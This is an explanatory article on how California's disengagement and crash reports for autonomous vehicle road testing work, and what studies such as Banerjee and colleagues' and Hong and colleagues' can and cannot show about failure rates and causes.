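# What road tests of autonomous vehicles show about their failures: disengagement reports, crash reports and their limits

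## How autonomous vehicles are tested on public roads and what must be reported

An autonomous vehicle (AV) has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can do all of the driving. Companies develop these systems in simulation and on private ground, then test them in ordinary traffic, usually at first with a trained person in the driver's seat who takes over when something goes wrong. Much of this testing happens in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report on it since 2014. Most public evidence about how AVs fail comes from two kinds of report. Disengagement reports listed each time automated driving ended because the technology failed or because safety required a human to take control. Crash reports describe collisions. Researchers have used both to study how often the systems fail, which parts fail, how people recover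 from failures and how AVs compare with human drivers. California dropped disengagement reporting in April 2026 but still collects crash reports.

### Levels of driving automation

Regulators and companies take most of their vocabulary from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels are based on the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment. It covers steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to it, but not choosing a destination. Each level assigns parts of this task to a human or to the system, and specifies a fallback, the party that must act when the automation fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

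| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
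| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a human could. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, places, speeds, weather and hours for which their makers designed them. Mercedes-Benz, for instance, has permission to offer automated driving on certain California freeways and highways during the day at up to 40 miles per hour, but not in heavy fog or snowstorms. When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash.

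The levels describe a system's design, not its performance. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, a Level 4 system remains Level 4 while a company employee supervises it. California's rules also treat a test vehicle as autonomous whether or not somebody is monitoring it. Some researchers use the terms more loosely, calling every test car with a human fallback Level 3. The boundary that matters for reporting is between Levels 2 and 3, because a company testing a system below Level 3 did not have to file disengagement reports.

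### The parts of the system and the people around it

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied California's reports from September 2014 to November 2016. They pieced together a general model from technical documentation because manufacturers had not disclosed the architecture of their vehicles. In this model, sensors such as cameras, radar, GPS and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data about the surroundings. A recognition or perception system uses the data to identify objects such as cyclists, lane markings and red lights. A planner and controller chooses the vehicle's next motion, and a component called the follower signals the actuators that steer, brake and accelerate.

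When a pedestrian steps off a curb, an autonomous vehicle's cameras and lidar have to register a shape, the perception system has to classify it as a person and track where it is going, the planner has to decide to yield, and the brakes have to respond. A fault at any of these points can keep the car from slowing down, so it is hard to tell from the outside which part failed. A fault in one part can also cause errors in the next. If the perception system recognizes the pedestrian half a second late, the planner may choose an action that would have been sensible half a second earlier. Banerjee and colleagues also included the test driver and the drivers of other vehicles in their model, since a takeover can fail for lack of time and another motorist can misread what the autonomous vehicle is about to do.

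The test driver has to watch the road, the vehicle and the automated driving system together and be able to take control immediately. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for the 2026 testing rules, the driver must have held a valid license for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. The driver must also have had no convictions for drunk or drugged driving in the previous ten years. The company must teach its test drivers what its system can and cannot do, and give them practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Test drivers are the company's employees, contractors or designees, and the company also writes the reports.

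A driverless vehicle has no such person on board, but someone may help it remotely. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In one of its examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The ADS still does the driving, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time.

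### What counted as a disengagement

The former rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to "disengage the autonomous mode and take immediate manual control of the ...". For driverless vehicles, the definition covered deactivations required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

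Under this wording, a company does not have to report a test driver switching to manual control at the end of a shift. If the driver takes over because a truck ahead is drifting, the company has to report it only if it judges that safety required the takeover. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes later described the old duty more broadly than the text does, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies that read the rule differently could have reported different totals for identical driving.

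Researchers usually divide disengagements by how they began. The system starts an automatic disengagement, typically after detecting a fault, while the test driver starts a manual one, often as a precaution. A planned disengagement is one the company reports as part of a scheduled test.

The raw entries that Banerjee and colleagues reproduce are short. Volkswagen's log for November 12, 2014, at 18:24:03, contains the words "Takeover-Request" and "watchdog error". A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm when a program stops responding, so this was an automatic disengagement. For a highway drive in May 2016, Waymo, the company that began as Google's self-driving project, logged "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" under the label "Safe Operation". That label echoes the second half of the state's definition and suggests that the driver took over to avoid danger. Nissan's entry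 for January 4, 2016 is harder to classify, because the software failed but the driver ended the automated driving: "Software module froze. As a result driver safely disengaged and resumed manual control."

The planned category is even less clear. Bosch, the car-parts supplier, and GM Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, filed all of their disengagements as planned. Together they account for 2,351 (44%) of the 5,328 disengagements that Banerjee and colleagues analyzed. The researchers believed that the companies had planned the tests but that the disengagements occurred naturally. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe planned disengagements as products of fault injection, in which engineers cause a failure on purpose to see how the system copes. Induced failures are little help in estimating how often the system fails unprompted, so it is unclear whether nearly half of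 the early data can be used for that purpose.

In the early years each manufacturer also chose its own format, and the researchers had to convert scanned pages into text before they could analyze them. The later rule was more specific. For each disengagement a company had to give:

- the type of road or parking facility, and whether the vehicle had a driver at the time
- the facts that caused the disengagement, in language a non-technical reader could follow
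- the party that initiated it: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger

The annual report also had to give the miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month. It covered December 1 through November 30 and was due by January 1.

### What it would take to measure resilience

A single disengagement can show both that the software failed and that the safeguards around it worked, because somebody caught the problem. Engineers use the term resilience for a system's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover without harm. For an AV, the system is the vehicle, its supervisors and its operator.

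Measuring it takes at least four quantities: the time the system spent operating (*T*), the number of failures in that time (*F*), the number that ended in recovery (*R*) and the number that ended in harm (*H*). If every failure ends one way or the other, *F* = *R* + *H*, and the rate of harm splits into two factors:

*H*/*T* = (*F*/*T*) × (*H*/*F*)

The first factor is how often the system fails, and the second is how often a failure gets past every safeguard. A test car with weak software and an excellent driver can fail often while few of its failures get past every safeguard. Removing the driver may change the second factor completely, even if the software stays the same.

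Banerjee and colleagues point out that the California DMV data lack information about when a system was operating, which is needed to calculate the traditional measures of resilience (availability, reliability and safety). They instead used disengagements per mile and accidents per disengagement.

Miles driven are a poor substitute for hours driven when comparing vehicles that operate in different places, because their speeds differ. If two cars each drive 1,000 miles and fail once, their failure rates per mile are equal. But if one averages 10 miles per hour downtown and the other 50 on a freeway, the first runs for 100 hours and the second for 20, so the freeway car fails five times as often per hour.

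Disengagement reports are also an imperfect count of failures. They may include cautious takeovers when nothing had failed, and they would omit faults that neither the system nor the driver noticed. The rule required companies to describe what caused a disengagement but not how it ended, such as whether the vehicle recovered or anyone was harmed. Researchers have to look for the outcome in the separate crash reports.

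### California's permits and who reported what

California's legislature first permitted AV testing on public roads in 2012, through SB 1298, and the DMV wrote the detailed rules. The order adopting the first rules, which Autoblog (2014) reprinted, barred operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as the law and those rules allowed. At that stage, every test vehicle needed a test driver.

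On April 2, 2018, the California DMV began offering two more kinds of permit, one for driverless testing and one for deployment. A second *Order to Adopt* from the DMV defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorized testing program. In practice, a deployment permit lets a company offer its vehicles for public use. Companies testing AVs may carry members of the public but may not charge them. Passenger services also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which lists its permits in *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*.

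Under the 2018 rules, what a company had to report depended on its permit:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements and test miles, to the DMV each year | Required | Required | Not required |
| Crashes, to the DMV | Required | Required | Not required, though companies filed them |
| Crashes, to the federal regulator, from 2021 | Required | Required | Required |

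California's crash rule for test vehicles, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone within ten days. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began collecting AV crash reports in 2021 under a Standing General Order, which applies regardless of which state permit a company holds.

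Companies never had to report disengagements by deployed vehicles. A company could therefore run the same software on the same streets under a testing permit and a deployment permit, and would have to report disengagements only from the test driving. The reports also left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

The DMV replaced this system on April 28, 2026. Companies must now report crashes under every type of permit, and they must report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking instead of disengagements. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 before deployment. Heavy vehicles, which the old rules banned, must complete 500,000 miles at each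 stage. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test heavy trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

### The scale of testing

Vehicles with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Banerjee and colleagues had data on about 1.1 million miles from the program's first 26 months. Of the 9 million miles, 4.192 million, or nearly half, were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. Nobody sat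 in the driver's seat to take over on those miles, so "disengagement" meant something different there from what it had meant in 2014.

By the Assembly's count, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58, and six could test without one. By October 23, the number testing with a driver had fallen to 26, according to the California DMV (2026). On November 5, the DMV listed six companies with driverless testing permits and four with deployment permits: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox.

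Deployment now accounts for much of the driving. According to the Assembly's briefing, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. The briefing does not divide those miles by permit, but Waymo could charge for rides only under its deployment permit, so the disengagement rule probably never applied to most of the passenger miles.

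## Disengagement counts: how often humans took control, and whether the rate fell

Banerjee and colleagues studied California's early disengagement record, treating the vehicle, its software, its test driver and the surrounding traffic as one system. The 12 manufacturers in the study reported 5,328 disengagements over 1,116,605 autonomous miles between September 2014 and November 2016, or one every 210 miles. Almost no company's rate was close to this average. Waymo drove 95% of the miles but reported 9% of the disengagements, or one every 2,285 miles, while the other companies together averaged one every 12 miles.

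### From scanned pages to a dataset

The researchers used Tesseract, a Google text-recognition program, to convert the scanned reports to text. They converted pages by hand when the scan was too coarse or the table too unusual for the program. They then put the data from the companies' different formats into one set of fields. A language-processing program sorted the written descriptions by cause, using a dictionary of phrases that the researchers had checked. Sorting mistakes could distort the findings about causes, but not the rates below, which depend only on the number of disengagements and the miles driven.

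Those two totals agree with the company figures in the paper, but those figures don't show how many different cars took part. The paper's total of 144 cars adds 61 from the first annual report to 83 from the second, so a car that drove in both years counts twice. The company entries for the second year add up to 85, not 83, and some companies, including GM Cruise, gave no fleet size.

Banerjee and colleagues left Uber, BMW, Ford and Honda out of their statistical analysis because these companies reported too few disengagements. This removed only four disengagements and left 5,324 from eight manufacturers.

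### Rates by manufacturer

The rates below are disengagements per 1,000 miles. The first two columns of rates show each company's disengagements divided by its miles in each annual report. The last column shows the median that Banerjee and colleagues calculated from rates for individual cars.

| Manufacturer | Total miles | First report | Second report | Median per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.745 |
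| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 17.4 | no data | 18.1 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 24.3 | 54.0 | 26.3 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 71.4 | 7.1 | 41.3 |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 473 | 15.3 | 177 |
| Tesla | 550 | no data | 331 | 250 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 589 | 499 | 565 |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 668 | 1,467 | 811 |

Waymo's median is 0.000745 disengagements per mile and Bosch's is 0.811, more than 1,000 times as high. The paper puts the disparity between companies at nearly 100-fold, which is about right for Waymo and a mid-ranking company but far too low for Waymo and Bosch. It also puts most companies' medians between 0.01 and 0.1 per mile, although only Volkswagen, Delphi and Nissan fall in that range.

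A median across cars can differ widely from a company's overall rate, because a car that drove ten miles counts as much as one that drove ten thousand. GM Cruise's median was 177 disengagements per 1,000 miles, but its overall rate for the two years was 28.

A similar choice explains why Banerjee and colleagues report an average of 262 miles per disengagement instead of 210. They say they got their figure by "aggregating per car and per manufacturer", which means averaging ratios. Dividing total miles by total disengagements gives 210, which is how many miles the cars drove per disengagement overall. If one car drives 1,000 miles with one disengagement and another drives 100 miles with ten, their individual rates of 1,000 and 10 miles per disengagement average 505. But together they drive 1,100 miles with 11 disengagements, or 100 miles per disengagement. Weighting the eight manufacturers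 equally would give an average of 307, so the paper's 262 must depend on how the researchers weighted individual cars, and it can't be reproduced from the company totals alone.

The average of 210 miles per disengagement depends heavily on Bosch and GM Cruise, which drove about 1% of the miles but reported 44% of the disengagements. Without them, the average rises to 371 miles.

### Whether the early rates fell

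For the whole group, miles per disengagement rose from 159 in the first report to 270 in the second. Without Waymo, the figure fell from 14 to 9. Most of the remaining companies' systems had not become worse, but Volkswagen, which had a fairly low disengagement rate, reported no driving in the second year, Delphi drove less than a fifth as far as before, and Bosch more than doubled its disengagements on about the same mileage. An industry average can therefore rise or fall because of which companies are testing and how much they drive.

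Tracking each company separately is more informative. Six companies reported miles in both years. Waymo's disengagement rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, Nissan's to a tenth and GM Cruise's to a thirtieth. Mercedes-Benz's rate fell slightly, while Delphi's and Bosch's more than doubled.

This does not quite match the paper's account, in which the rate fell for most manufacturers except Volkswagen, Bosch and GM Cruise. The researchers based that statement on a graph of cumulative disengagements against cumulative miles, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a graph, any constant rate produces a straight line with a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means that the rate is falling. GM Cruise drove only 285 miles in the first year, and a line fitted to all of its points can look quite different from a comparison of its two annual totals. But those totals clearly show a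 large fall, from 135 disengagements in 285 miles to 149 in 9,730.

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that AVs were still in a "burn-in" phase, the early part of a product's life when engineers are still finding and fixing defects. In a mature system, the curve of cumulative disengagements would flatten until further driving added almost none, but Waymo's had not done so after a million miles. The conclusion holds whichever average is used. At its second-year rate, Waymo would still have had about 19 disengagements per 100,000 miles.

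The researchers also found that median disengagement rates fell for most companies, by as much as a factor of ten, but the differences between cars grew because the worst performers did not improve along with the typical ones. Waymo was the exception, as its median fell nearly eightfold and the differences between its cars shrank.

### The correlation between miles and disengagements

Banerjee and colleagues found that disengagements per mile tended to fall as cumulative miles rose. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They took this as a sign that manufacturers were continuously improving their systems.

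The trouble is that miles appear in both quantities. If *D* is the number of disengagements and *m* the number of miles, then

log(*D*/*m*) = log *D* − log *m*

Subtracting log *m* pulls the result down wherever *m* is large, even if disengagements have nothing to do with miles. When log *D* and log *m* are unrelated, the correlation between log(*D*/*m*) and log *m* is

*r* = −*s<sub>m</sub>* / √(*s<sub>m</sub>*² + *s<sub>D</sub>*²)

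where *s<sub>m</sub>* and *s<sub>D</sub>* are the standard deviations of log *m* and log *D*. If the two vary equally, *r* is −0.71. If log *m* varies twice as much, *r* is −0.89.

The eight companies' totals come very close to this case. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles and Waymo reported 464 in more than a million. Across all eight companies, the correlation between log disengagements and log miles is −0.05. If disengagements are first divided by miles, the correlation becomes −0.92, or −0.81 without Waymo. The −0.92 is stronger than the correlation in the paper, and it comes from only eight points, which don't track change over time.

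These differences between companies are real, at least as the companies reported their driving. A rate of 464 disengagements in a million miles is much lower than 182 in 550 miles. But a comparison in which no company's performance changes over time cannot show that any company improved. Driving more may have made Waymo's system better, or Waymo may have driven more because its system was already better. Banerjee and colleagues used finer data than the company totals, and the cumulative miles on one axis are not the same as the miles in the rate, so the exact share of their −0.87 that is built in is unknown, though it could be most of it.

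Taking logarithms adds a further bias. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst has to drop or alter any observation without a disengagement. Among the observations that remain, a car that drove 10 miles must have a rate of at least 0.1 per mile, whereas one that drove 1,000 can have a rate as low as 0.001. Equally reliable cars would then seem to do better the further they drove. The paper's tiny *p*-value for its correlation (7 × 10<sup>−56</sup>) does not remove these biases. It measures how improbable the pattern would be by chance if every observation were independent, but repeated observations of the same few companies are not independent.

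Banerjee and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each manufacturer, which is a better test because it removes differences between companies. These lines generally slope downward. Companies that started with high rates improved most over a given distance, which the researchers attribute to "low-hanging fruit", the faults easiest to find and fix. The annual totals fit that explanation for GM Cruise and Nissan, but not for Bosch.

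*Autonomous vehicles: disengagements, accidents and reaction times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) and *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) used the same early reports. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), both studies analyzed causes and related disengagements per mile to cumulative miles. Banerjee and colleagues say the two studies summarized the tabulated data, whereas theirs used the written descriptions. All three studies found a falling rate, but their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be, since they drew on overlapping reports and all related a per-mile rate to miles driven.

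### Modeling disengagements as recurrent events

Before December 2017, researchers working across companies had only monthly totals from the DMV's data. After that, companies reported the date of every disengagement, which let Hong and colleagues use methods that reliability engineers apply to machines that fail, are repaired and return to service. They studied the period from December 1, 2017 to November 30, 2019. Of the 34 manufacturers that reported disengagements in that period, they chose four that had tested extensively: Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox.

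Their models estimate an event intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. For vehicle *i* on day *t* it is

λ<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = λ<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × *x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the distance vehicle *i* drives on day *t*, in thousands of miles, and λ<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the baseline intensity, the company's rate of disengagements per thousand miles on that day. If the baseline is 0.1 and a car drives 50 miles a day, its intensity is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 disengagements a day, or about one every 200 days. The baseline can change as the software changes. Adding up a vehicle's intensity over a period gives its expected number of disengagements.

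The model treats disengagements as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the intensity may vary with time. Once the intensity is known, disengagements in one period do not affect the chance of disengagements in the next.

To estimate the baseline, the researchers looked for the curve that made the observed disengagement dates most probable. A curve fits better the higher it is on the days when disengagements happened, but fits worse the more disengagements it predicts over all the miles driven. If the rate is constant, the best estimate is total disengagements divided by total miles. If disengagements are concentrated earlier in the period than the miles are, the best curve slopes down.

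Hong and colleagues tried three standard formulas from software reliability. The simplest, the Musa-Okumoto model, has a baseline of

λ<sub>0</sub>(*t*) = θ<sub>2</sub> / (1 + θ<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>2</sub>*t*)

where θ<sub>2</sub> is the starting rate and θ<sub>1</sub> determines how quickly it falls. A θ<sub>1</sub> of zero means no change. The Gompertz and Weibull models have a third parameter and can take more shapes. The researchers also fitted a spline, a flexible curve joined together from short pieces, to see whether the formulas were missing anything.

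This approach avoids the main problems with the earlier correlation. The models track each company separately over calendar time and use miles only to account for exposure. Vehicles with no disengagements stay in the data, and their miles lower the estimated rate.

| Company | Vehicles | Miles | Disengagements | Average per 1,000 miles | Estimated rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
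| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | constant, about 0.6 |

Cruise showed the clearest improvement. Its estimated disengagement rate fell by about three-quarters, and it had the largest fleet and the second-largest number of disengagements.

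Waymo's decline was smaller and less steady than the summary figures suggest. Putting the published coefficients into the Gompertz formula gives a rate of 0.076 per 1,000 miles on the first day, a peak of 0.094 about eight months later and 0.056 at the end. The spline fitted Waymo's data clearly better than any of the three formulas, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility, which suggests that the true rate fluctuated more than those formulas allow.

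Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is the weakest result. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles driving about ten miles a day. With so little driving, a few disengagements produce a very high rate, so the later fall may be due as much to the small early sample as to better software. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the large uncertainty but still conclude that Pony AI's system improved a lot.

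Zoox's disengagement rate showed no trend. The best-fitting model reduced to a constant rate of 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles (95% confidence interval 0.459 to 0.767), which equals the company's disengagements divided by its miles.

The researchers also tested whether some vehicles within a fleet had higher disengagement rates than others after accounting for mileage, and found almost no sign of this at any of the four companies. In the earlier data, by contrast, the gaps between cars had widened. Fleets may have become more uniform by 2018, or most cars may have had so few disengagements that real differences would have been hard to detect. Waymo averaged fewer than two disengagements per vehicle over the two years, and Cruise about one for every two vehicles.

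Some of these estimates are probably less certain than the published graphs indicate. In simulations, the study's 95% confidence bands contained the true curve less than 95% of the time for small fleets. They came close to 95% only for fleets of more than about 200 vehicles, and only Cruise had that many. The study also assumes that each car drove the same distance every day within a month, because companies reported mileage only by month. The data included no usable measure of traffic, speed or road type, so a falling rate may partly reflect easier driving.

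### The later rates

Individual companies' disengagement rates mostly fell over the long run. According to The Robot Report, a robotics trade publication, Waymo drove 5,596 miles per disengagement in 2017 and 11,017 in 2018. Over the same two years, Cruise's figure rose from 1,254 to 5,205 and Zoox's from 283 to 1,923. At the low end of the 2018 list, Apple averaged 1.1 miles per disengagement and Mercedes-Benz 1.5. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 miles for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise in the reporting year ending in November 2020.

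December 2024 through November 2025 was the last full year before California dropped the requirement. The company figures below come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which used the DMV's data to argue against Uber's plans for robotaxis with Nuro's technology. The last column shows the range consistent with chance variation at 95% confidence, assuming disengagements occur independently.

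| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 | 19,234 | 17,000 to 22,000 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.549 | 646 | 570 to 740 |

Zoox's rate was about one thirty-sixth of the constant rate that Hong and colleagues had estimated for 2017 to 2019. Nuro's rate rose, as its miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in the previous year to 646. Waymo's rate fell from the previous year, according to Consumer Watchdog, but was still more than 50% higher than in 2020.

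Chance cannot explain the gaps between the three companies, but the gaps do not show which system was most reliable, because companies differ in what they report and where they test. The California DMV states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

The three companies together drove 4.72 million of the year's more than 9 million test miles. The remainder is close to the 4.192 million driverless test miles that the State Assembly counted, so the figures in the table probably cover only testing with a driver on board.

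### How the group of testers changed

In its early years, the program included many companies testing on a small scale. In the year ending in November 2024, 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads and nine had left the program, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Test driving fell from a record of about 9.1 million miles the year before to 4,498,066 miles, of which 552,895 were driverless.

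The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* attributes the drop in reported test miles mainly to Waymo's move from testing to deployment, which took its miles out of the reports. That move probably explains less than half of the drop. Waymo's test miles fell from about 4.8 million to 2.9 million, according to *Waymo and Zoox Lead the Way in AV Testing*, a Cities of the Future summary of an analysis in the trade publication EE Times. This decrease of 1.9 million miles is about two-fifths of the total drop. The summary also points to Cruise, which lost its driverless testing permits in late 2023 after years as one of the two largest testers. Zoox's test miles, meanwhile, grew to almost a million.

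Such a move makes Waymo's disengagement rate harder to interpret. Suppose a company drives 2 million routine miles with 20 disengagements and 1 million miles on unfamiliar roads with 80. Its overall rate is one disengagement per 30,000 miles. If it moves the routine driving to a deployment permit, it reports only the other million miles, and the rate rises to one per 12,500 even though the cars drive the same as before. A shift like this may explain the increase in Waymo's rate since 2020, but there is no way to find out without disengagement data from the deployed cars.

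Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that driverless taxis were carrying passengers almost 5 million miles a month in the state by September 2025. Cruise had stopped operating in late 2023, so the growth came only from Waymo. At that pace, Waymo drove as many miles with passengers in three weeks as it reported from a full year of testing. A year later, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in a single month, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

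## Written disengagement descriptions: which parts of the system failed

A disengagement rate doesn't show what went wrong, so researchers rely on the description, often a single phrase, that the company filed with each disengagement. They have sorted thousands of these descriptions into causes by hand, with keyword lists or with language models, and their results differ a good deal. Much of the difference comes from how they defined the categories and which companies they included.

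### From a log entry to a cause

Banerjee and colleagues built their model of the vehicle with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. Each controller sends commands to the level below, receives feedback and uses it to update its internal model of what it controls. In an AV, for example, the planner may command the car to slow down, and feedback about the traffic lights updates its internal model of the road. If that internal model is wrong, the planner can issue an unsafe command even though nothing has broken. The analyst follows each loop of commands and feedback to find where it could go wrong.

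The researchers used the model to list the places where a fault could occur. They then went through the logs several times to compile a dictionary of the phrases that companies used for faults. For each log entry, a program counted the keywords it shared with each fault tag and assigned the tag with the most matches. Entries with no matches were tagged "unknown". The researchers grouped the tags into two broad categories, one for machine learning and design and the other for the computing system, and divided the first into perception and planning-and-control.

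For example, Nissan's entry for May 25, 2016 gives the date, the time and the name of the car, then reads "The AV didn't see the lead vehicle" and adds that the driver safely took over. The words about the driver don't help identify the fault, since Nissan used almost the same ones when a software module froze. The words about the lead vehicle point to the tag "Recognition System", which covers failures to recognize the surroundings correctly. That tag falls under machine learning, so the entry counts as one perception fault. The reason the car missed the vehicle is unknown. A dirty lens, a gap in the training data or a delayed sensor message could all have led to the same description.

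Some tags overlap. The researchers define "Hang/Crash" as a watchdog timer error, yet they tagged Volkswagen's "watchdog error" as "Computer System". This doesn't affect the broad results because both tags belong to the computing system. The "AV Controller" tag causes a bigger problem. It counts as a system fault if the controller ignores commands and as a machine-learning fault if the controller makes a bad decision, and a one-line log may not show which happened.

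### The 64% finding

Banerjee and colleagues attributed about 44% of disengagements to perception, 20% to planning and control, and 33.6% to the computing system. Adding the first two figures gives the paper's best-known result, that machine learning was the primary cause of 64% of all disengagements.

The paper's table of causes covers only five companies, however, and the researchers set Tesla aside because 98% of its entries had no known cause. Multiplying the percentages for the other four by their numbers of disengagements gives these counts:

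| Manufacturer | Perception | Planning and control | Computing system | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 287 | 215 | 70 | 0 | 572 |
| Waymo | 248 | 47 | 169 | 0 | 464 |
| Volkswagen | 8 | 0 | 216 | 36 | 260 |
| Nissan | 67 | 49 | 19 | 0 | 135 |
| All four | 610 (42.6%) | 311 (21.7%) | 474 (33.1%) | 36 (2.5%) | 1,431 |

Machine learning accounts for 921 of the 1,431 disengagements, or 64.4%. But these four companies filed only 27% of the 5,328 disengagements in the study. Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and GM Cruise filed 70%, and the table gives no causes for theirs. The 64% therefore describes only four companies. Across the whole study, machine learning's share could be anywhere from 17%, if it caused none of the disengagements without a published cause, to 91%, if it caused all of them.

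Even among the four, the machine-learning share ranges from 3% at Volkswagen to 88% at Delphi. Volkswagen's figure may reflect what it reported more than its technology, since all of its disengagements were automatic. A computer can detect that one of its programs has stopped responding, but usually not that it has overlooked a cyclist. A log of only automatic disengagements will therefore contain many computing faults and few perception errors.

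The researchers' table puts 36% of Waymo's disengagements under the computing system and 64% under machine learning. This contradicts their statement that Waymo, unlike the others, reported more computing faults than machine-learning faults. They suggested that Waymo's extensive testing had removed many problems with perception and control.

Banerjee and colleagues counted weather, construction zones, emergency vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as perception problems because the car has to interpret them from sensor data, which also raised the total. This is partly reasonable, since a car that can't cope with roadworks has a shortcoming. But Waymo's "recklessly behaving road user" then counts as a machine-learning failure even if the car detected the other driver correctly.

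The paper does not give the number of these external cases. If it is *x*, leaving them out of the machine-learning total reduces its share to

(921 − *x*) / 1,431

A later study attributed 12% of its disengagements to the environment and other road users. If the same proportion applied here, *x* would be about 172 and the machine-learning share would fall from 64% to 52%. If *x* were 206, about a third of the perception cases, machine learning would no longer account for a majority.

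### How the same event lands in different categories

Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, studied the first round of annual reports, which make up the first half of Banerjee and colleagues' data. They called automatic disengagements "passive" and manual ones "active". They sorted the passive cases into hardware, software, weather and road surface, and the active cases into software limitations, hardware, emergencies and precautionary interventions.

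Software caused most disengagements in both groups. For "Company A", identifiable as Waymo from its mileage, it caused 82% of passive disengagements and more than 75% of active ones. The published percentages for the passive group fit 222 software cases, 38 hardware, 11 weather and one road surface. Lv and colleagues also counted perception, localization, decision making, path planning and vehicle control as software. Such a broad category was almost certain to rank first, and its share is compatible with the 36% that Banerjee and colleagues attributed to Waymo's computing system.

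Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, started with 159,840 disengagements recorded up to November 2018. Two companies had filed about 147,000 of them and described every human takeover only as "operator takeover". The researchers excluded these, along with planned tests, unclear cases and some others, which left 5,731 disengagements, or 3.6% of the total. Planning problems made up 35% of those, hardware and software 26%, perception 21%, the environment and other road users 12%, and control 7%.

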